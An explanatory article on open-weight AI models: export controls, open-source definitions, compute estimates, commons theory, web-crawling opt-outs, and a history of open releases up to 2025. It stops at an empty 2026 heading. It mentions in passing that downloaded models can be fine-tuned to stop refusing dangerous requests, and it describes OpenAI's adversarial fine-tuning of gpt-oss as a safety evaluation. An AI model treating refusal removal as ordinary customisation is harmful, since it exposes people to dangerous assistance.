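# Open-weight AI models under export controls, and the history of the argument that AI is a commons

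## What are open weights, export controls and a commons?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Companies in China, the United States and several other countries publish such models, and many of the people who use them describe AI as a commons, a resource that a community shares under rules it helps to make. An export control, by contrast, is a government rule that requires a company to get permission before it sends a listed item abroad or gives one to a foreign person. Both ideas can apply to the same weights, and whether open access lasts depends partly on how the two interact.

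### What a download gives

A language model is a very long calculation, called a neural network, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The calculation contains billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program changes these numbers slightly, over and over, so that the predictions improve. The finished numbers are the weights. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, defines a model as the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the parameters, including the weights, and the code that runs them. The weights are the expensive part because only training produces them.

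Large models are much easier to copy than to run. The model card for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at about four bits each, so the file is roughly 1.4 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes equipment that few individuals own. The copy of the card in Dell's catalogue names a server with Nvidia B300 chips as the compatible machine.

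Someone with both the file and the equipment can run the model without an internet connection and without telling its developer. They can inspect it by reading the weights and recording what happens inside the network as it runs. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, whether to handle a company's paperwork or to stop it refusing dangerous requests. They can also pass on copies, altered or not. The developer's licence may forbid some of these things (Moonshot released K3 under its own licence), but nothing in the file enforces the licence. The NTIA (2024), an agency of the US Commerce Department, saw the main benefit as letting small companies, researchers, non-profits and individuals build on work they could not have paid for.

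With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers. The user sends a request through a website, an app or a programming interface and gets an answer. The provider can record requests, refuse some of them, raise the price, replace the model or cut off a whole country. It may let customers fine-tune the model, but on the provider's machines and terms.

A company can offer a model only as a hosted service at first and release its weights later. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI opened hosted access immediately and promised the full weights by 27 July 2026. Until the weights came out, K3 was as closed as any commercial American model.

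### Open-weight and open-source

Developers often use "open-source" for any model with downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative set a stricter standard on 28 October 2024, when it announced version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (*OSI officially releases its definition for Open Source AI*, 2024). The definition takes four freedoms from the free software movement: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it. It then sets out what a person would need to exercise them.

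Ordinary software is open source only if its source code is available. For an AI system, the Open Source Initiative requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Open weights alone provide only the parameters. Someone who downloads them can change how the model behaves but cannot retrace how the developer made it or check what went into it.

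The definition requires developers to share the training data they legally can, but they may describe the rest. Young's *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (2026) somewhat loosely describes the training data as a key element of the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends the rule with the case of medical AI, where privacy law may allow a hospital to train on patient records but not to publish them. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) welcomed the definition as a clear statement of what does not count as open source, but called the data requirements still contentious.

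Before the Open Source Initiative released the definition, volunteers tested existing models against it. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, most of them research models from non-profit groups. The better-known "open" models Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft) and Mixtral (Mistral) failed because they lacked required components, had restrictive legal terms, or both. The Open Source Initiative does not treat these results as certifications.

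How much the shortfall matters depends on what a person wants from the model. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, argues that users can customise and improve an open-weight model far less than an open-source one, and that outsiders cannot investigate it as thoroughly. These are serious limits for a researcher who wants to audit a model or build its successor. A government that wants to keep a capability from a rival will care much more about the weights, because the weights and a modest amount of code are enough to use it.

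### Training compute and mixture-of-experts models

Rules that single out powerful models need a measure that officials can check. A common choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition.

The usual estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When a model processes one token (a word or a piece of a word), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then runs the calculation backwards to find out how each parameter ought to change. This costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so it adds four operations. The total is six per parameter per token:

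training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which is small when the text the model reads at one time is shorter than about twelve times the model's internal width. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

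The Commission states the formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Most large open-weight models of 2026 use a different design, called a mixture of experts. Much of the network is divided into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time. Including the parts of the network that handle every token, 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active, or just under 4 per cent, according to Moonshot AI.

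Models carry so many idle parameters because extra experts give them more room to store what they have learned without adding arithmetic to each step. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the South Korean government's "sovereign AI" project. Its developers raised the number of experts from 192 in the previous version to 256. The total grew to 688 billion parameters, while the active count stayed at 33 billion. Extra experts do take up more memory, because any of them may be needed for the next token and the machine normally has to keep them all in memory.

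Since idle parameters do no arithmetic, the sensible estimate for a mixture-of-experts model puts the active parameters into the formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report of the Chinese company DeepSeek on its open-weight V4 models, gives the larger one, V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters in total, 49 billion of them active, and 33 trillion training tokens. So:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

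Using total parameters instead of active ones would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times too high. This error matters legally because the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in its "systemic risk" class, which places extra duties on the developer. The correct figure for V4-Pro is about 3 per cent below that threshold, so the error would wrongly trigger the presumption.

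Even the correct count does not show whether V4-Pro is above the threshold. It covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, whereas the European Commission also counts later fine-tuning and the production of private synthetic data. The Commission tolerates an error of 30 per cent and, when a developer uses distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), leaves out the compute that went into the parent model. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how the company trained separate specialist models and then distilled them into one, so it is unclear how much of that work would count. A developer can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached, but outsiders rarely have those figures.

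### How an export control works

Under an export-control system, officials list the goods, software and technical knowledge they consider sensitive, often for military reasons, and the destinations or users for which each item needs a licence. An exporter who needs a licence applies to the agency in charge, which grants it, refuses it or attaches conditions. Exporting without a required licence is illegal.

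In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, regulates exports of most civilian and dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations. These define an export broadly, as a shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner" (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*). Compliance guidance from the University of Pittsburgh gives email, telephone conversations and posting on the internet as examples.

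An export can also take place within the United States. BIS's *Deemed exports* defines a "deemed export" as sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person who is in the country. A laboratory demonstration or a spoken briefing can be enough. Citizens, permanent residents, and refugees and others with protected status do not count as foreign persons. An archived guidance page, BIS's *Deemed Exports*, lists universities and high-technology research institutions among the typical users of deemed export licences.

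The rules also have to assign the release to a country. Suppose an American company shows controlled technology to an engineer who was born an Iranian citizen, later became a Canadian one, and has no permanent residency anywhere else. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the release is an export to Canada, because only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency matters. The separate American rules for weapons are stricter. As Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, they count every citizenship the person holds or has ever held, so the same release would also be an export to Iran.

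If a government added model weights to its control list, some export rules would apply to them easily. A company that sent weights to a data centre abroad would be an ordinary exporter, and one that let a foreign engineer copy them at head office might need a deemed-export licence. Open publication is harder to license because an application normally names a recipient and a destination, while a public download is available to anyone in any country. American law has long left openly available technology outside the controls altogether, under an exception known as the published exclusion.

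### Where weights sit among economic goods

Economists sort goods into four types by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a loaf of bread. It is excludable if somebody can keep people from using it, for example by charging admission.

| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread; hosted access when computing capacity is short | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea |
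| **Not rival** | Club good: subscription television; unpublished weights; hosted access when capacity is plentiful | Public good: a radio broadcast; published weights |

Weights are non-rival whether or not they are published, because one person's use of a copy doesn't reduce anyone else's. Publication changes only whether people can be excluded. While the file sits on the developer's servers, the developer decides who gets it, so unpublished weights are a club good, though the club often has only one member. Once the file is on the open internet and others have copied it, no single party controls who gets it. A licence can still deter a cautious company, and a state can block a download site, so published weights are a public good in practice but not a pure one.

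Hosted access is excludable, since the provider can close any account. It is also partly rival, because a chip working on one customer's request has less capacity for the next. When demand exceeds supply, the provider has to ration access by price, queue or quota. Users of published weights still face this shortage, since they need chips to run the model, and chips are private goods.

None of the three forms of AI falls in the common-pool cell, where the classic overused commons belongs, so people who call AI a commons cannot mean that users will exhaust the weights. Their claim could still hold, because "commons" also describes a way of governing things, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied.

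### Copies already made and releases still to come

Once an owner publishes a model's weights, nobody controls access to them, and nobody can dependably restore that control. An export control can therefore stop a future release, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

EU rules let the European Commission ask a provider to take a general-purpose model off the market, but this power has a limited effect on open-weight models. If a model is available only through hosted access, a recall would work almost completely, because the provider can switch it off for every user. The provider of an open-weight model can delete its own download page, and hosting sites may remove theirs, but a copy already saved on a drive in another country will keep working. A government can still threaten people who use such a copy or try to keep the necessary chips from them, but it then has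 to police users and hardware one by one.

The effect of an order to withhold a model's weights depends heavily on timing. Between K3's launch and the publication of its weights, such an order to Moonshot AI could have kept the model available only through the company's own interface. A month after publication, the same order would have affected only the company's future releases.

Future releases matter because downloaded models fall behind. Users can keep fine-tuning them, but the best closed models keep improving. DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that V4-Pro is roughly three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. If open releases stopped, that gap would grow for as long as closed developers kept advancing, and people with the old copies could close it only by training a new model from scratch. For a model like V4-Pro, that would take about 10²⁵ FLOP, along with training data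 and code that don't come with the weights.

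## Why do people call AI a commons, and does the word fit?

The best-known text about commons, "The Tragedy of the Commons", warns against them. In this 1968 article in *Science*, the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to every herdsman. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything he earns from it, while the whole group shares the damage to the grass. Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 but costs the group 3 in lost grazing. The owner's share of that cost is only 0.3, so he gains 0.7 overall, although the group as a whole loses 2. The other nine have the same incentive, so they also add animals, until the pasture is ruined.

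Ostrom, in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, credits the economists Scott Gordon (1954) and Harold Demsetz (1967) with clear accounts of this kind of overuse before Hardin's, and notes that Hardin put more stress on the users being trapped. Hardin saw two ways out, private ownership and government control.

Ostrom found a third option besides private ownership and government control, in which the people who use a resource make and enforce their own rules. For *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared Swiss alpine meadows, Japanese village forests, Spanish irrigation canals and other shared resources, some of which local people had kept in good order this way for centuries. In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), Hess and Ostrom argue that Hardin described open access, where no rules exist, rather than a managed commons, and that he wrongly assumed the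 herdsmen hardly talk to each other and think only of their immediate interest.

The successful groups shared eight broad features that the failed groups lacked, such as clear boundaries and penalties that start small, though their specific rules differed. Ostrom called these features design principles. According to *Ostrom Design Principles*, a summary from the Ostrom Workshop, the research centre she co-founded at Indiana University, the users themselves develop the institutions that succeed.

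### From pastures to knowledge

Hess and Ostrom define a commons as "a resource shared by a group of people that is subject to social dilemmas". In a social dilemma, such as overgrazing, people who each act sensibly for themselves leave the group worse off. Knowledge does not run out, and it usually becomes more useful as more people share it, so its dilemmas are different. People may use it without helping to maintain it, or owners may restrict access to it. By this definition, a commons need not be open to everyone, and it can be run badly.

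Whether Ostrom's principles apply to knowledge is uncertain. She derived them from small, homogeneous communities, and Hess and Ostrom left it to further research whether they apply to anything as large as the knowledge commons. Five years later, Hess (2012), in *The Unfolding of the Knowledge Commons*, still listed the lack of tests on global commons as a gap in the field. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the comparison between knowledge commons and traditional commons but considers them fundamentally different.

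Legal scholars approached the subject through the history of enclosure, in which European landowners and states withdrew communal rights to fields, pastures and forests over about five hundred years. Boyle (2003), in *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain*, argued that expanding intellectual property rights were doing the same to ideas and information. He recognised that the analogy is imperfect. Overuse cannot deplete a song or a gene sequence as it can a pasture, so the economic case for owning one is the need to pay people to create it. But creators also build on earlier work, which stronger rights make more expensive to use. Both points apply to AI, because a developer needs money to train a model and other people's text to train it on.

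Free software offered a working alternative. Under the GNU General Public License, which Richard Stallman wrote in 1989, anyone may use and change a program, but whoever distributes a modified version must offer its source code on the same terms. A company can profit from the shared code but cannot distribute a closed version of it. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler generalised from Linux and similar projects in "Coase's Penguin" (2002) and *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). He used the term "commons-based peer production" for large-scale work that volunteers coordinate without managers or market prices. It works best when people can divide a project into small independent pieces and combine the results with little effort. It also helps if contributors already own the equipment, which for software is a personal computer.

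Training a frontier model fits Benkler's conditions poorly. It normally takes one long run on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and no volunteer has that hardware. The work around the run is easier to divide, and many volunteers clean data, write tests and build the software that runs finished models.

### How the argument reached AI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Its founding statement said researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish papers, blog posts or code, and that the organisation would share any patents with the world. The statement included no promise to publish trained models and gave the public no part in decisions.

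OpenAI's website now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but the phrase originally ended "as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the press release with that wording on the day it came out, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words. The statement that people cite as a founding promise of openness therefore had a safety condition from the start. The mission in OpenAI's 2016 tax filing, which the software developer Simon Willison has compiled along with later versions, refers instead to distributing AI's benefits. A company can distribute benefits widely through a hosted service without releasing the weights.

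Other groups came closer to the free-software model. Volunteers on the chat service Discord started EleutherAI in 2020 because they wanted an open counterpart to GPT-3, OpenAI's closed language model. They assembled a large public text collection, the Pile, and trained models on donated computing time. In 2021 and 2022, more than a thousand researchers took part in BigScience, a workshop coordinated by the company Hugging Face. They trained a multilingual model on a French public supercomputer and set up working groups on data, ethics and licensing.

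Mark Zuckerberg, who runs one of the world's largest companies, then made the case in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", a July 2024 essay. He compared Meta's Llama models to Linux and argued that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He said openness would also benefit Meta, which did not make its money by selling access to models and wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform. A year later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* that Zuckerberg now cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason to hold some models back.

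### Three claims that share a word

People who call AI a commons may mean that published weights are a public good, that users should govern AI, or that open weights stop a few firms or states from dominating everyone else. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, a government could publish a model without giving users a say in how it is governed, and a cooperative of hospitals could govern a model together but keep it from outsiders.

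**Published weights are a public good.** This claim requires only that one person's use doesn't limit another's and that excluding people is impractical. Weights that many people have already copied largely meet both conditions. But the claim doesn't extend to the next model, and markets tend to underproduce public goods because the producer captures only part of the benefit.

Suppose a model costs $200 million to train. The company expects to earn $500 million if it keeps the weights private and $300 million if it publishes them, since other hosts will then sell access to the same model. Publication would still cover the training cost, and the public might gain billions from it. The company nevertheless earns $200 million more by keeping the model closed. A developer that looks only at revenue will train and publish a model when

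revenue with open weights > training cost, and revenue with open weights > revenue with closed weights.

Neither condition includes the public's gain. That gain can affect the developer's decision to publish only if somebody pays the developer for it, or if the developer has a reason besides revenue to publish.

**Users should govern AI.** AI is a commons in this sense if the people who depend on a model can influence what its developers train it on, which requests it refuses and whether the next version comes out. Downloading a model lets them change their own copy without asking anyone, which no fisherman can do with a shared lake, but it gives them no vote on the next version. In free software, the right to start a rival version, or fork, puts pressure on the maintainers because the fork can keep developing. A forked model puts less pressure on developers because it falls behind unless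 its maintainers eventually pay for another large training run.

Open weights prevent domination only if the open models are good enough to replace the closed ones, enough independent organisations can run them, and new releases come from several sources. If every strong open model came from two companies, or from companies under one government, users would depend on those publishers instead of on the companies that host closed models.

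Hess and Ostrom describe a similar weakness in academic publishing. When libraries bought paper journals, having copies in many places protected the contents. Once libraries began licensing digital journals instead, a publisher could withdraw a title from all of them at once. Downloaded weights resemble the paper journals, and they protect their users against a host that raises prices or cuts off a country. But users still depend on developers to release new models, just as libraries depend on publishers for new issues.

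### Published weights against Ostrom's principles

Hess and Ostrom's eight principles can serve as a rough test of the claim about user governance. The results differ between weights that are already public and the next model.

| Ostrom's principle | Weights already public | The next model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | None: anyone can download | Clear, but they enclose a company, not its users |
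| Rules that fit local needs | Users adapt their own copies | The developer plans for its own market |
| Users can help change the rules | For their own copy, but not the licence | Seldom |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules | Authorities can do little about private copies | A state can forbid or license the release |
| Monitoring of members' behaviour | Nobody can see most private use | The developer monitors itself, with some outside evaluation |
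| Graduated sanctions | A lawsuit over the licence, with few milder steps | None that users can impose |
| Cheap ways to settle conflicts | Online forums, without binding power | None between users and developer |
| Nested layers of organisation | Hosting sites and user groups, loosely linked | Mostly a company hierarchy |

The poor score in the middle column matters less than it seems to, because most of these principles exist to stop people from taking too much, and copying a file doesn't use it up. A fishing village needs to know who may fish because each boat reduces the catch. Hess and Ostrom also warn against treating the principles as a prescription, so a poor score does not show that sharing weights is unworkable.

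The comparison with a commons is harder to defend when it comes to building the next model, which takes money, chips and skilled labour that can run out. The second principle in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a table in the journal *Ecology and Society*, ties the rules on how much a user takes to rules on the labour, materials or money that the user puts in. For example, an irrigation farmer who takes water helps to clear the canal, whereas someone who downloads a model usually owes its developer nothing except compliance with the licence.

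People who download a model give something back by finding faults, writing faster software for running it and publishing fine-tuned versions, and the developer can learn from all of this. In free software, though, a good improvement can go straight into the main program. A fine-tuned model is another set of weights, which the original developer cannot simply add to the next training run. These contributions also do not pay for computing time.

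BigScience came closest to satisfying both columns. Its members helped decide what data to use and what the licence should forbid, and the French state supplied the computing time. The project was democratic and large, but it ran on a one-off grant. A later white paper on "public AI", published in 2025 by Open Future and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, called for lasting public investment in computing, shared data and openly available models. South Korea's sovereign AI project shows that governments will pay for large models. Public funding solves the revenue problem, but it also gives the state more influence over what is produced.

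The communities Ostrom studied lasted partly because they could exclude outsiders and make members contribute. AI developers could do the same by restricting models to paying members, who would then vote on the next model. This would be closer to a commons in Ostrom's sense, but the models would no longer be open-weight, a conflict that talk of an "AI commons" tends to hide.

### Whom corporate openness serves

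David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West published the best-known critique of open AI in *Nature* in 2024, under the title "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters". They accept that openness can make systems easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but dispute that it leads to a fairer distribution of power. To build or use a large model at scale, people still need computing power, data, skilled labour and development software, and a few large companies control much of the supply. The standard software tools also came from large companies, PyTorch from Meta and TensorFlow from Google.

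On this view, a company can gain from openness in several ways. Outsiders improve its software without pay and learn to build products around its designs, so the company can more easily hire them or buy what they build. A free model also takes revenue from competitors that sell access to theirs. And a company that presents itself as the defender of openness can argue more persuasively against regulation.

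Zuckerberg's essay supports much of this account, since he openly gives Meta's commercial reasons in it. But other people still benefit, even if the motive is selfish. IBM and Intel paid programmers to work on Linux because it was good for their businesses, and other Linux users got a better operating system. Similarly, a clinic that runs a Llama model on its own machines keeps its records private, regardless of why Meta released the model.

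The Linux comparison is weaker on sponsorship. Many companies pay for work on Linux, so the others can carry on if one leaves. A frontier model usually depends on one developer's budget. Zuckerberg's shift between 2024 and 2025 shows how quickly a company can reconsider, and users had no way to hold Meta to its earlier position.

Widder, Whittaker and West argue most effectively against the claim that open weights prevent domination. Their critique leaves the public-good claim largely intact, because people can freely copy a file regardless of who made it or why. They wrote mainly about the power of large American companies, but that picture is now more complicated because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish some of the strongest open weights. This gives users more suppliers but not cheaper chips, and it allows a second government to restrict releases.

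### Training data as enclosure

Critics also make a more basic objection, that training the models was itself an act of enclosure because developers turned shared material into private property. Millions of people wrote the web pages, books and forum posts that language models learn from, and few of them agreed to this use.

The comparison fails if taken literally, because a villager who lost grazing rights could no longer use the field, whereas a web page is still there after a developer copies it. The charge has two better versions. One is that the public supplied the material but a company owns the result and profits from it. Open-weight developers can answer that they give the result back to the public, although they give it to everyone rather than to the particular people who wrote the text. The other is that writers and publishers have reacted to AI training by closing off their sites,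 which shrinks the shared material even though nobody took it away.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured this reaction across about 14,000 web domains behind three public training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, using archived copies to trace the sites' crawling rules back to 2016. Most websites that want to keep out crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, list them in a file named robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the tokens in these collections came from sites that fully blocked an AI crawler. By April 2024 the figure was 5 to 7 per cent. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent within a year. Restrictions on crawling were more widespread in terms of service, where they covered 45 per cent of C4.

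Longpre and colleagues counted a site as restricted if it fully blocked at least one of several organisations, so no single developer faced the whole total. Among C4's largest sources, sites holding 25.9 per cent of the tokens blocked OpenAI, while those blocking Meta held only 4.1 per cent. Sites holding 13.3 per cent blocked Common Crawl, the non-profit whose free archive of the web is the basis of all three collections.

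Later studies give lower numbers, mostly because they count different things. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites and found that 10.6 per cent fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler. The share was 25.2 per cent among the top thousand and 34.2 per cent among news outlets. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, looked at ordinary sites as well as popular ones. Of 3.4 million reachable sites in five Central European countries, about 1.3 per cent opted out of AI training, with national rates from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. These rates are somewhat too low because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block it. A comparison with the Slovak domain registry suggested that such lists miss about a third of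 the opt-outs in Slovakia.

Most of the web is still open. The closures are concentrated among large, professionally run sites, which supply a disproportionate share of the text developers want.

Lawenda also asked who had decided to opt out. Under EU law, developers may mine text they can lawfully access unless the rights holder objects in machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect such objections. The law assumes that the rights holder chose to object, but in the Czech Republic, default settings of website platforms and hosting companies produced 78 per cent of the opt-outs. When a vendor switched the opt-out on by default, 60 to 95 per cent of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1 per cent when owners had to switch it on themselves. These findings weaken both sides' preferred readings of the numbers, because many opt-outs do not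 record an author's refusal and the absence of an opt-out is poor evidence that an author agreed.

The restrictions may also hurt open projects more than the companies that provoked them. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new consent and payment protocol, notes that robots.txt cannot specify a price or a licence. Longpre and colleagues had warned that it also cannot distinguish commercial crawlers from research crawlers, so publishers who want to block the first may block both. Large companies can get the text in other ways, such as through licensing agreements, which a university that relies on Common Crawl does not have. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some newspapers, including *The Times*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, admitted OpenAI's crawlers under such agreements while blocking those of other developers.

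Old copies of web text reduce the effect of blocking because anyone who has them can still train on them, though they will not contain anything the blocking sites publish later. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text, and found that over 20 per cent of the material gathered before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl from those same pages. They found no general decline in educational quality in the newer collections, but the share of text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent between the 2020 and 2025 releases of the parent collection, FineWeb. This fall is consistent with blocking by reputable outlets, but comparing two releases cannot prove that blocking caused it.

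Some reformers want data holders to set conditions on AI training instead of refusing it. In 2025 Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the widely used copyright licences, proposed "CC signals", with which the holder of a collection could ask AI developers for credit, a contribution in return or an open model. This resembles Ostrom's rule that those who take from a resource help to maintain it. Compulsory payment would compensate more people, but it risks what the legal scholar Michael Heller called in 1998 the tragedy of the anticommons, in which a useful resource goes underused because too many owners can each demand a fee or refuse permission. A company with billions in revenue could negotiate with thousands of publishers, but a successor to BigScience probably could not, so it would need the publishers to exempt it and the protocol to reliably distinguish its crawler from a commercial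 one.

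## Was frontier AI ever open?

For a short time around 2019, anyone could download some of the most capable language models. From 2020 the best ones were mostly closed. A handful of organisations chose to publish models that lagged behind them, at first by about two years and later by some months. Developers shared papers, methods and software tools much more widely than weights, although the leading American companies have published less about their best models since 2023.

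### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In the late 2010s, most language models came from researchers who usually published their results along with the means to check them. In 2018 Google released the weights and code of BERT, a model for analysing text, under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets people use, change and sell the material. A year later it did the same with T5, whose largest version had 11 billion parameters, and also published the code for rebuilding the training text.

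OpenAI departed from this custom in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a version less than a tenth of that size. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training code and the training text because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI had already said in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would probably reduce what it published.

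OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, had trained and published their own copy of the full-size model. OpenAI put its own model's weights under a lightly modified MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but never released the training text.

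Frontier AI was closest to being open at the end of 2019, when the full GPT-2 and T5, a model seven times larger, were both public. That ended in February 2020, when Microsoft announced a larger model, the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, and let only a small group of academics try it.

OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in a May 2020 paper. The paper explained the design, the mix of training data and the test results in detail, but people could use the model only through a programming interface, and at first only if OpenAI approved them from a waiting list. OpenAI said it chose this arrangement because paying users would fund its research, few outsiders had the machines to run so large a model, and it could cut off people who abused it. In September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model.

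GPT-2 is clearer evidence than GPT-3 that OpenAI took the safety argument seriously, because OpenAI had no paid product to protect in 2019. With GPT-3, safety and revenue were both reasons to keep the weights private, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

### The open copies of 2022

Three groups set out to give researchers something like GPT-3. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. It published the weights and training code under Apache 2.0, and had already published the training text, the Pile. No later model in this history was released as completely, but GPT-NeoX had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and came out 21 months after it.

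Meta's OPT-175B followed in May 2022. It was as large as GPT-3 and, by Meta's account, performed about as well. Meta argued that researchers could not properly study models they could access only through an interface. It published its training code and the engineers' logbook of crashes and restarts, but it gave the full-size weights only to researchers who applied for them, and it prohibited commercial use.

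In July the BigScience workshop released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Anyone could download it after accepting a licence that banned specific harmful uses. The group also made part of the training text available.

By then GPT-3 was no longer the leading model. In April 2022 Google had described PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, but had not released its weights. The general public discovered language models that November through ChatGPT, a hosted service.

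### Llama, from a leak to a product strategy

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with up to 65 billion parameters. It reported that the 13-billion-parameter version, which is small enough to run on a single good graphics chip, beat GPT-3 on most tests. Meta again limited the weights to approved researchers and non-commercial work. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another. Meta sent takedown requests to some websites but could not get the copies back. The first open-weight model that was both strong and cheap to run therefore reached the public against its developer's terms.

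OpenAI launched GPT-4 eleven days after the leak. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, design, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. The company had withheld GPT-3's weights but described its method, and it withheld both for GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly.

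Meta, by contrast, released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. The model was free to download and use commercially, with two main restrictions. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, which affected only a few of Meta's largest rivals, and nobody could use the model's output to improve a competing language model.

Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many standard tests into one score. The largest Llama 2 model scores 113, and GPT-4, released four months earlier, scores 126. That 13-point gap is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is about 8 points. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, about 26 times as much as Meta used for Llama 2.

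A year later Meta had closed most of that gap. It trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the estimate for GPT-4. Meta reported scores close to those of the best closed models of July 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also began letting people train other models on Llama's output if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. But it narrowed other terms. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave people and companies based in the European Union no right to use the versions that read images.

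### DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek published R1, a similar model, on 20 January 2025 and reported that it performed about as well as o1. DeepSeek's paper described the training method, which rewards the model for correct answers to problems that a program can check. DeepSeek licensed R1 under the standard MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation, but did not release the training data or the full training code.

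OpenAI was already ahead again, since it had shown results from its next model, o3, in December. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. The update scored 142 points on Epoch AI's index, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February and five points below o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a technology closed gives only a brief advantage in such a fast-moving field. He saw publishing as more cultural than commercial, and thought it helped the company attract talent.

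Within two weeks of R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, the company fine-tuned a gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that the model stayed below the company's own threshold for high risk.

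OpenAI gave up little by publishing gpt-oss. Two days later it launched GPT-5 as a hosted service, which scores 150 on the index, compared with 141 for gpt-oss-120b. Even among open-weight models, gpt-oss was probably not the best. A version of Qwen3 that Alibaba released eleven days before gpt-oss scores 146, although the two models' error ranges overlap.

### The releases of 2026

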